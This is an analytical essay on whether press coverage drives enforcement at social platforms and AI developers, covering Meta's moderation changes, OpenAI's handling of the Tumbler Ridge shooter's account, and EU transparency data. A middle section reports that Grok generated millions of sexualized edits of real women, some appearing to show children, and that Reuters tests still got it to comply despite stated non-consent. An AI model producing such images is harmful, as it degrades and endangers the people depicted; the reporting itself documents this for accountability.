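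Meta kept the lists after the scandal. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reports that the company accepted many of the Board's recommendations but would not disclose who was covered. In April 2024, Meta renamed the list-based part of the program Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

### Press coverage and changes to the rules

Counting every rule change avoids the bias that comes from studying only scandals. The Platform Governance Archive, a collection of past versions of platforms' published policies, records 252 substantial changes at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between 2007 and early 2021. Political scientists have compared the timing of these changes with 19,560 articles about the three companies from British and American news outlets, about a third of which were negative.

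They added up the critical coverage a platform had received since its last policy change and estimated how this affected the chance of another change at any given moment. Each additional unit of critical coverage was associated with a 6% higher chance. The association was strongest in the first three months after a change and disappeared after about 32 weeks. Policy changes did not predict more bad press in the following month, which makes it less likely that the companies' announcements caused the criticism.

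This is the best evidence that publicity affects platforms' rules in general, not just in famous cases. It doesn't establish the cause, because the same event can produce both bad press and a rule change. Some of the results would also be unexpected if platforms were responding to particular complaints. Criticism of their policies had no stronger effect than criticism of anything else, and heavier coverage of regulatory action was associated with fewer changes. The comparison didn't account for the content of each change, so a company that was criticized over hate speech and then revised its privacy policy would count as responding.

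Bad press may also influence platforms indirectly, through third parties such as advertisers. *Empire and the megamachine*, a comparison of two controversies over social media content, describes how cautious multinational advertisers pushed platforms to put "brand safety" first. If an advertiser threatens to leave because of a news story, the story was necessary, but the company may have acted because it feared losing revenue.

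A change in a platform's written policy doesn't necessarily mean a change in enforcement. A platform can rewrite a rule after a scandal and apply it as before, or quietly tell reviewers to be stricter without changing the rule. Barrett and Kreiss, who study political communication, argue that platforms are harder to hold to account because they constantly revise their policies. These revisions also make consistency harder to check, since two similar posts a few months apart may have come under different rules.

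### Removals that nobody writes about

The main evidence against the claim is the volume of routine enforcement. While the Board was studying cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. If journalists had asked about 1,000 of those every day, they would have covered one in 100,000. Over three months in early 2025, the company acted on 366 million pieces of spam and a billion fake accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Hardly any of that could have depended on a news story about the post or account involved. Even for hate speech, Facebook was deleting about 66,000 reported posts a week when ProPublica asked about 49 posts.

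So the claim that platforms enforce their rules only when someone is watching is false. But publicity can still influence automated removals, because people choose the thresholds that trigger them. If executives lower a threshold after a scandal, software will remove millions more posts that no reporter asked about. Two users who post the same thing on the same day may then get the same result, while a third who posted it a month earlier got a different one. The volume of automated removals therefore shows that publicity rarely decides individual cases, but it doesn't show that publicity has little influence on the system.

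### Meta's looser enforcement in 2025

Meta's changes of January 2025 show how much a decision by a company's leaders can change those totals, and in this case political pressure favoured less enforcement. On 7 January Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and remove less content. He called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point" (The Washington Times, 2025). Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened in 2024 to send Zuckerberg to prison. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to such threats, Trump answered "Probably, yeah" (PolitiFact).

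Trump had an incentive to claim credit, so his answer is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a source quoted in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, who said Meta executives had given his officials advance notice. But Meta also had a real problem to fix. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta could have sincerely wanted to correct this and still timed the announcement for political convenience.

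The changes affected ordinary users through Meta's moderation settings. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for others to remove a post, and in some cases required several reviews. It also relied more on user reports for less serious violations. As a result, the number of pieces of hateful conduct Meta acted on fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. For bullying or harassment, the number fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

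Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment stays the same, so these figures are less impressive than they seem. If a company removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then cuts removals to 500 with the same accuracy, its mistakes will fall by half to 75, but 15% of its removals will still be wrong.

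A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta estimates by having people check samples of removed content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong, compared with the one or two in ten that Meta estimated for December 2024. Precision seems to have improved, but the earlier estimate is too rough to show by how much.

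Precision also doesn't count missed violations, which looser enforcement should increase. Meta measures these by prevalence, an estimate of how much of the content people view breaks its rules.

| Facebook | Before the changes | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals | One or two in ten (December 2024) | About 9% (mid-2026) |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | 0.07–0.08% (early 2025) |
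| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | About 0.09% (early 2025); 0.20–0.21% (mid-2026) |

The measured prevalence of violent and graphic content roughly tripled, though from a very low base. Meta says its effort to reduce mistakes contributed to the first small rise, and attributes the latest one to world events. Meta also changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples, which raised the measured prevalence in late 2025 without any change in what people were seeing. The figures therefore can't show how much more violence users saw because of the January 2025 decision.

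If official pressure caused the change, it was reactive, since Meta could have adjusted its thresholds earlier. But reactive enforcement is not always worse. If the pressure made Meta stop wrongly removing a large number of posts, it helped many users, just as Norwegians benefited when the company restored a famous photograph.

### How to test the effect of publicity

A convincing test would pair cases that received press coverage with cases that did not, where both involved the same rule, a similar post, language and history of violations, and a first report at about the same time. The researcher would then compare what the company did and how long it took, counting from when it first had the relevant facts. Counting from the news story would make a company look quick when it had ignored complaints for years. For the page that ProPublica asked about, the delay was about five years from the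 Anti-Defamation League's complaint, regardless of how quickly Facebook acted after a reporter called.

Matching alone would not be enough, because journalists choose the most shocking cases and a company might act faster on those anyway. Random selection would solve this. ProPublica had more than 900 posts and asked about only 49. It could have drawn a few hundred disputed posts from that collection, raised a random half with Facebook's press office, and checked the outcome of every post a month later. The half it didn't raise would have shown what Facebook did when no journalist asked.

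A third group of posts would separate the effect of publicity from that of careful review. Researchers could send these posts to the same senior staff in confidence, with a promise never to publish. If Facebook corrected 50% of the cases a journalist raised, 48% of the confidential ones and 5% of those left to the ordinary reporting system, careful review would explain the difference. If it corrected only 10% of the confidential ones, fear of publicity would be the likelier explanation.

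Even this design could miss the largest effect. If a story embarrasses a company into fixing a faulty threshold for everyone, decisions on posts that no journalist mentioned would improve as much as decisions on the posts in the story. A comparison made afterwards would then find no difference, although publicity had caused both improvements. To detect this, a researcher would need decisions on similar posts from before and after the story, along with the dates on which the company changed its thresholds. The company has those records and knows which cases came through its press office, so it could run much of the comparison on its past decisions.

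## Whether publicity drives enforcement at AI developers

AI developers keep similar records, but no outsider seems to have run such a comparison on them. The available evidence is a handful of episodes with well-documented dates. For each one, it helps to ask whether the company knew the facts before the press did, whether it changed a rule or only started applying an existing one, and whether it treated similar cases the same way when they got no publicity. Outsiders rarely know much about the unpublicized cases, so most answers to the last question are guesses.

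### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took her messages as a sign of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for a police referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

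On 10 February 2026 the woman killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the shooting. It did so before the Journal and CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported the ban later that month, so the shooting, rather than press coverage of the account, prompted OpenAI to contact the police.

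Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to them that if OpenAI found the attacker's first account now, it would refer it to the police. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders had missed. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

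According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI made the most important change before the shooting. She wrote that "several months ago" the company had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its referral criteria, and that it had since made the criteria more flexible. In response to the ministers, she announced a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems.

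| Date | What OpenAI did | Publicity and pressure around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Banned the account without telling police | None |
| "Several months" before February 2026 | Began loosening its referral criteria | Anger in August 2025 that it reported users at all |
| February 2026, after the shooting | Contacted police | News of the shooting, but not yet of the ban |
| 26 February 2026 | Promised police contacts and better detection | Press reports on the ban; meeting with ministers |
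| April 2026 | Apologized; published its flexible criteria | First lawsuits from victims' families |
| 30 October 2026 | Disclosed its referral count; promised regular reports | Dozens more lawsuits, including British Columbia's |

OpenAI had the relevant facts eight months before the coverage. But if O'Leary's dates are right, it was already changing the threshold that mattered most before anyone outside the company knew about the case. After the pressure, it mainly disclosed information, though it also added some safeguards.

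Outsiders can't confirm those dates. In February 2026, CP24 was still quoting an OpenAI blog post that described the police referral rule in terms of an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's dated log of policy changes wouldn't confirm the dates either, because the company changed its criteria for calling the police, which are not part of the usage policy. The rule against planning violence stayed the same throughout.

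O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", but OpenAI had already discovered it. If the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have reported this user before February. O'Leary mentions no such review, before or after the shooting. Such a review would have been the most direct way to treat earlier users like later ones, and it could still identify other people whom OpenAI banned under the old criteria and would refer under the new ones.

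### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals between July and September. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome.

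Monthly referral counts going back to early 2025 would help show what changed OpenAI's practice. If referrals rose in late 2025, when the company says it was revising its criteria, the shooting can't have caused that rise. A jump in March 2026 would point to the shooting or the pressure that followed it. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, but the first, due in early 2027, will cover only July to December 2026. It won't include a baseline from before the shooting unless OpenAI adds one, and the company hasn't committed to including referral counts.

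OpenAI cited two news stories as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

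Another case became public through an arrest in Florida. In May 2026 OpenAI reported a financial analyst to the FBI after he told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post. He described waiting in her gym's car park with flowers and drawing a gun if she refused to take him back. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. OpenAI made this referral before anyone had written about him, which counts against the idea that it acts only on public cases. But he had named a target, a weapon and a deadline, so he would probably also have met the stricter 2025 criteria. A harder test of the new criteria would be a user who writes about gun violence for days without naming a target.

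Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals by the company within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have reported the same alleged threat if it had been against a stranger.

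OpenAI's October announcement went beyond referrals. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will refuse to reconstruct them, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). It will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These changes cover every user, whereas Ananny and Gillespie's cycle of shocks would predict a narrow exception after a scandal, perhaps a special arrangement for Canada. They should also be easier to apply consistently than a rule that depends on motive, though ChatGPT will now refuse historians of terrorism who ask for a reconstruction.

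### The case against more referrals

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. A company also can't undo an arrest the way it can restore an account after a successful appeal. The Brazilian farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

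More reporting could make dangerous people harder to find. Huxiu suggests that users who expect surveillance may censor themselves, so that those who most need help stop mentioning their thoughts. It compares the dilemma with the Tarasoff case, in which a California court held that therapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten. But unlike a therapist, who usually knows the patient, OpenAI's reviewers know only the user's account.

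Before the shooting, public opinion favored privacy. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how many people were outraged at the surveillance when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users who threatened others. The outcry came two months after OpenAI had decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, so it can't explain that decision. But it complicates the claim that AI developers simply follow the latest headlines, because by O'Leary's account, OpenAI was making its referral criteria more flexible at about the time it was getting bad press for reporting too much.

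Flexible criteria also let publicity influence decisions without any change in the rules. A reviewer who has read about eight deaths may refer a borderline chat they would have dismissed a year earlier. OpenAI could measure this by having staff reassess a sample of chats from early 2025 without telling them the date or the original decision.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. That month Altman also apologized to the town for not alerting the police, in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students and teachers who were at the school, filed complaints on 2 September.

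*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a new allegation in the September complaints, that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police but were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane.

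One complaint makes the key allegation "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it without direct knowledge. If it is true, concern about publicity prevented enforcement long before any journalist contacted the company, much as Facebook's fear of angering prominent users shaped its cross-check program. The Journal's reporting supports a more modest version, in which some staff wanted to call the police and leaders decided against it. The reporting doesn't say which leaders made the decision or suggest that they were thinking about the company's image.

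The chats might show whether OpenAI followed its own rule in June 2025. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for them, but OpenAI refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued in September, claiming that a single phone call could have prevented the killings. That is hard to know, since police had already visited the attacker's home several times and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Until a court compels disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI interpreted a strict rule defensibly or failed to apply it.

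The lawsuits also make the effect of publicity harder to measure. By October, OpenAI faced claims from dozens of people, a province and the state of Florida, which had sued in June. These claims give the company a financial reason to report more users even if newspapers lose interest.

### Grok's edited images

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a rule that covered much of what went wrong in its case. Since January 2025 its usage policy had prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. At the end of that year X, the social network it then owned, gave users a button for editing posted pictures with Grok. People were soon asking it, in public replies, to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes. CCDH, the group that tested chatbots on violence, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which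 appeared to show children.

Journalists had reported in May 2025 that xAI's Grok would undress women in photographs on request. In August, The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. These stories warned xAI months before the new button made the problem far worse, but they did not lead to a lasting fix. Publicity alone was apparently not enough until the number of images and the number of governments objecting grew much larger.

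xAI then acted in steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. People who paid could still make the same images, and anyone could use the separate Grok app. On 14 January, with regulators in several countries investigating, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. This changed the rule as well as its application. A bikini is not obviously pornographic, so the old policy may not have forbidden many of the images that caused the outcry.

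The new restrictions worked only in part. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and colleagues to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualized versions. In mid-January, after the new restrictions, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and later that month with 29 of 43. In many of these tests, the reporters told Grok that the person in the picture did not consent. Competing chatbots refused the same kind of request. Grok's public account on X, however, had largely stopped producing such images. These tests are from January, so they don't show how Grok behaves today.

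xAI applied one policy to its public account and its private chatbot, but it restricted the public account first and more effectively. This is the closest thing in the episode to a controlled comparison, and the result is what one would expect of a company responding to embarrassment. Concern for the victims could also explain it, since a degrading picture posted under a woman's own photograph hurts her more than one that a stranger keeps to himself. But the private chatbot's images could easily end up online too, and by mid-January xAI knew what people were using its tools for.

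### Microsoft and an Israeli surveillance unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft ordered a review. On 25 September, 50 days after the story, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians when the story was published.

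How much Microsoft knew beforehand is less clear than in xAI's case. In May 2025, after earlier press reports and staff protests, it announced that its reviews had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get because it doesn't look at its customers' data, which would excuse the delay. But he also said that the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as internal documents and messages. The company therefore already had at least some of the evidence, but needed the Guardian's reporting to know where to look.

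Microsoft's action was therefore reactive in a weaker sense than xAI's. Microsoft may not have ignored a violation it knew about, but it seems not to have looked hard for violations by a valuable government customer. Testing whether it now treats such customers alike would require knowing whether it has searched the records of other intelligence agencies that use Azure. Smith's announcement covered only one unit, and Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

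### A banned user with a large audience

Individual users can also get a ban reviewed by publicizing it. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular AI agent OpenClaw, over what it called suspicious activity. Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, posted the notice on X. An Anthropic engineer publicly replied with an offer to help, and Steinberger had his account back within hours, TechCrunch reported.

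A user's post on X is usually poor evidence because it leaves out what the company saw. Here, the engineer's reply and the quick reversal suggest that the ban was a mistake. They don't show that the post caused the reversal, since an ordinary appeal might also have succeeded, though it would probably have taken longer. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and few of the people who filed them are likely to have heard from an engineer the same morning.

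Resolving some users' appeals faster than others' is unequal treatment, even if every appeal eventually gets the right answer. A programmer who loses access to Claude for three weeks is more likely to miss a deadline than one who loses it for three hours. Anthropic could measure the difference by comparing the waiting times of users whose complaints its employees noticed on social media with those of everyone else. A single case can't show how large that gap is, and the news rarely covers users whose posts got no reply.

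### Cases the developers found themselves

Developers also publicize violations that nobody had reported. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026), OpenAI says it banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI started by investigating some AI-generated social media posts, then found a website full of copied research, with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles it checked on the site, 34 were real academic work under the wrong authors' names.

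Outsiders have confirmed that the institute misused people's names. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a professor listed as one of the institute's experts said she had no association with it. At least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were also listed but had not heard of the institute. The evidence that the accounts belonged to Russians comes mainly from OpenAI, although Meta also acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI had shared.

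OpenAI had little public pressure to respond to. Most of the campaign's posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and OpenAI rated the campaign's reach at the low end of the third level on a six-level scale. The newspapers covered the campaign because OpenAI had exposed it, whereas in the Grok case the publicity came first.

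In October OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two more campaigns (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated that campaign at level five, the highest rating of any campaign it had disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). In an earlier report, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). That report came out in the same week in February as OpenAI's letter to Canada's ministers, so the company was publicizing its vigilance against influence operations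 while explaining to a government why it had not called the police in a different case.

These reports show that developers sometimes act without bad press. They are much weaker evidence that enforcement is consistent, because the company chooses which cases to publish. Banning foreign propagandists costs little revenue and offends few customers, and exposing them brings good coverage. Social platforms have published similar reports for about a decade, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and during some of those years Facebook was giving prominent users extra protection. An AI developer could likewise be excellent at catching Russian influence campaigns but slow to act against a large customer.

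Anthropic's ban totals are better evidence against the view that publicity drives enforcement, because the company did not hand-pick them. Newspapers could have mentioned only a tiny fraction of its 11.4 million bans in early 2026, although publicity may have influenced the thresholds for those bans, as at Meta.

### The bias in studying public cases

Publicized cases give a distorted picture of how often developers act late. Suppose a developer learns of 1,000 serious violations in a year, deals promptly with 950 and ignores 50. Reporters cover only 5 of the violations it stopped, because those seldom make a good story, and 10 of the ones it ignored, because those continue and do damage. The developer then acts on all 10. Newspaper readers see 15 cases, and in two-thirds of them the developer acted only after the coverage, even though it ignored just 5% of the violations it knew about. Someone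 who read only the developer's threat reports might see 20 well-handled cases and no ignored ones, and get the opposite impression.

Hindsight adds to the problem when the story is about violence. If OpenAI banned 1,000 people for violent chats in 2025 without calling the police, and one of them later killed someone, the public would learn about that one, and her messages would look like an obvious warning. A fair judgment of the decision not to call the police would require comparing her messages with those of the other 999 to see whether anything set hers apart at the time. If nothing did, OpenAI could not have reported her consistently without reporting all 1,000.

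Publicity still matters. In the example of the 1,000 violations, the developer enforced its rules promptly in 95% of cases. Of the remaining 50, it acted only on the 10 that reporters found. Sceptics and defenders could both find support in that record, and the 40 violations that the developer knew about and left alone would appear in neither the newspapers nor the threat reports.

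## Whether transparency reports made moderation more consistent

A transparency report could show how many known violations a company did not act on, if the company counted them. Publishing figures might also make its decisions more consistent. To publish an error rate, a company has to measure it, and may find that it makes far more mistakes in one language than in another. If its competitors publish the same figures, outsiders can see which company is doing worse and press it to improve. Staff who want more reviewers or a better classifier can use the figures to make their case to managers. But this works only if the figures measure errors, companies count in the same way and someone at the company acts on the results. Social platforms have published reports for long enough to test whether reporting has made moderation more consistent.

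### Facebook's voluntary reports

Facebook's early reports were mostly about governments. In 2014, for example, the company added figures on national security requests and on content it restricted under local law, according to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). In May 2018 it began publishing regular figures on enforcement of its own rules, and a year later it added figures on appeals and restored posts.

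Civil society groups wanted fuller reports, and set out what platforms should disclose in a voluntary standard called the Santa Clara Principles. Urman and Makhortykh compared large platforms' reports with the second version of these principles and found only partial compliance, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023). Snapchat complied fully, and Google did best on disclosing government involvement, but many platforms fell short on disclosing how they handle users' reports of bad content. Such a comparison measures only what a company publishes, so a platform could comply fully and still treat its users unevenly.

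Facebook's best-known figure is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the company samples views of content, and at least two reviewers decide whether each sampled item breaks the rules, with a third to settle disagreements. In the last quarter of 2021, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.02% to 0.03%, or two or three views in every 10,000.

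Prevalence is a useful measure of missed violations because it includes posts that nobody reported. But it doesn't count wrongful removals, so a manager judged only on lowering prevalence could succeed by removing anything doubtful. It can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a platform has 990 million views in its main languages, where prevalence is 0.02%, and 10 million in a small language, where it is 1%. Overall prevalence would be 0.03%, but people who use the small language would see violating content 50 times as often as people who use the main ones.

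Meta breaks down its counts of restored content by rule, which gives a better idea of where its mistakes might be. The last column below shows the amount of content Facebook restored divided by the amount it acted on.

| Facebook, October–December 2021 | Acted on | Appealed | Restored | Restored, as share of acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised hate | 1.6 million | 35,700 | 127,300 | 8.0% |
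| Spam | 1.2 billion | 21,600 | 54.1 million | 4.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 8.2 million | 799,400 | 363,900 | 4.4% |
| Hate speech | 17.4 million | 769,800 | 293,000 | 1.7% |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.2 million | 3,800 | 6,100 | 0.02% |

Facebook's count of restored content includes posts it put back without an appeal. It restored about 2,500 times as many pieces of spam as users appealed, so it must have restored nearly all of them this way. The count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Still, Facebook restored one in 12 or 13 of the items it acted on as organised hate, but only about one in 4,000 of those it acted on as violent or graphic. A manager could at least use those rates to decide which rule to review first.

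These figures are totals by rule and don't distinguish between kinds of user, so they could not have revealed cross-check, Facebook's program of extra review for prominent people. Cross-check was probably the largest known inconsistency in Facebook's enforcement. A leak exposed it more than three years after Facebook began publishing enforcement figures.

### What EY checked

In August 2020, Facebook promised an independent audit of its enforcement figures (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). It chose the accounting firm EY, which examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021. In May 2022, EY concluded that the company had calculated them fairly "in all material respects" and that its controls over the process were suitably designed.

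The controls covered how data was collected, processed and published. According to Meta's summary of the scope (2022), the company computes its metrics at least twice, using separate software, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. EY's work therefore makes it unlikely that Meta invented or badly miscounted its figures.

EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". If Facebook had wrongly removed a million posts and reported a million removals, EY would have treated the figure as correct. The exclusion also seems to limit EY's assurance about the prevalence estimates, since they depend on reviewers labelling the sampled content correctly. In Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Meta repeated its view that "no company should grade its own homework", but EY checked only whether Meta had counted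 its moderation decisions correctly, not whether the decisions were right.

Meta also said in 2022 that it would measure and report the accuracy of its enforcement decisions. It published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, more than three years later.

### The EU's database of individual decisions

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a user's content or account must give a statement of reasons and submit a version without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began doing so in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was new because earlier reports mostly gave totals for six months or more, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

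Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. The two sources often contradicted each other. Facebook reported that it had removed 94% of violating unpaid content automatically, and Instagram 98%, but neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated. TikTok, by contrast, reported a lower share of automatic removals for content other than ads (45%) than appeared in the database (95%), although the periods only partly overlapped.

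X's data were the least believable. The company reported about 2 million actions against accounts in 54 days, 74% of them automated. But it submitted only 466,400 statements to the database over 100 days and marked none as automated. It also classed 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and claimed to have acted on every item the day it was created.

Many of the fields that would help people check consistency were empty. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content, so nobody could compare how they treated different languages. YouTube filled in a keyword for 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". The database also had no proper way to record action against an account instead of a post, so companies typed various descriptions into a free-text field. As *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes,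 platforms formally complied but left out many informative optional details.

Poorly designed categories may explain some of the database's vague entries. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares these categories with the rules in platforms' terms and conditions and finds that they seem to cover partly different subjects. A moderator who removes a post under one of those rules may find several plausible categories, or none that fits well. The paper's evidence is limited, partly because its classifier agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and it doesn't show how much of the vagueness is due to companies being unwilling to be specific.

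Even complete entries wouldn't allow a proper test of consistency. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the format has had 35 fields since July 2025 and documents well who made each decision, under what rule and with what effect. But outsiders can't see the post or identify the user, so they can't check whether a decision was right or whether two similar posts got the same result. The database also contains only the actions platforms took. If a platform removes a threat by an unknown user and leaves up the same threat by a celebrity, only the removal appears.

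### Whether the 2025 templates helped

The European Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the templates, along with 630 million statements of reasons from the same eight platforms, and found that all eight still had problems. The table compares how many actions some of the platforms reported taking on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should roughly agree.

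| July–December 2025 | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

In the database, Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions in response to users' notices, but its report listed only 2,961, so it may have filed some actions under the wrong heading. Misfiling can't explain the whole gap, because all its statements of reasons together came to about 2.5 million. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell which source was right, or whether the companies had made mistakes or interpreted the instructions differently. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) had proposed checking both sources against platforms' internal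 data, which would settle the question.

The templates did get most platforms to publish error measures for their automated systems. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall (the share of violations caught) of 52%. All three figures can be true at once. Suppose a classifier checks a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and it catches 520 of those but wrongly flags 22 harmless posts. Its recall is 52%, and its precision is 96% because 520 of the 542 posts it flagged broke the rules. It made only 502 mistakes in a million, so its accuracy rounds to 100% even though it missed almost half the violations. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless when violations are rare, and a company that published only that figure would look almost perfect.

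Comparing platforms is harder. For user content, YouTube reported recall of 0.15% and Snapchat reported 95%. YouTube's figure for ads was 99.96%. The gap between the two companies on user content is surely too large to come from differences in how well their software finds violations, so they must be measuring different things, or one of them has made a mistake.

Very large platforms must report these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which is the requirement most relevant to consistency. Facebook and Instagram did this for all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead. Country is a poor substitute because a classifier that handles German well and Turkish badly could score well in Germany while making many mistakes about posts in Turkish. The Facebook and Instagram figures are still an improvement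 on 2023, when neither platform gave the language of the content in its statements of reasons.

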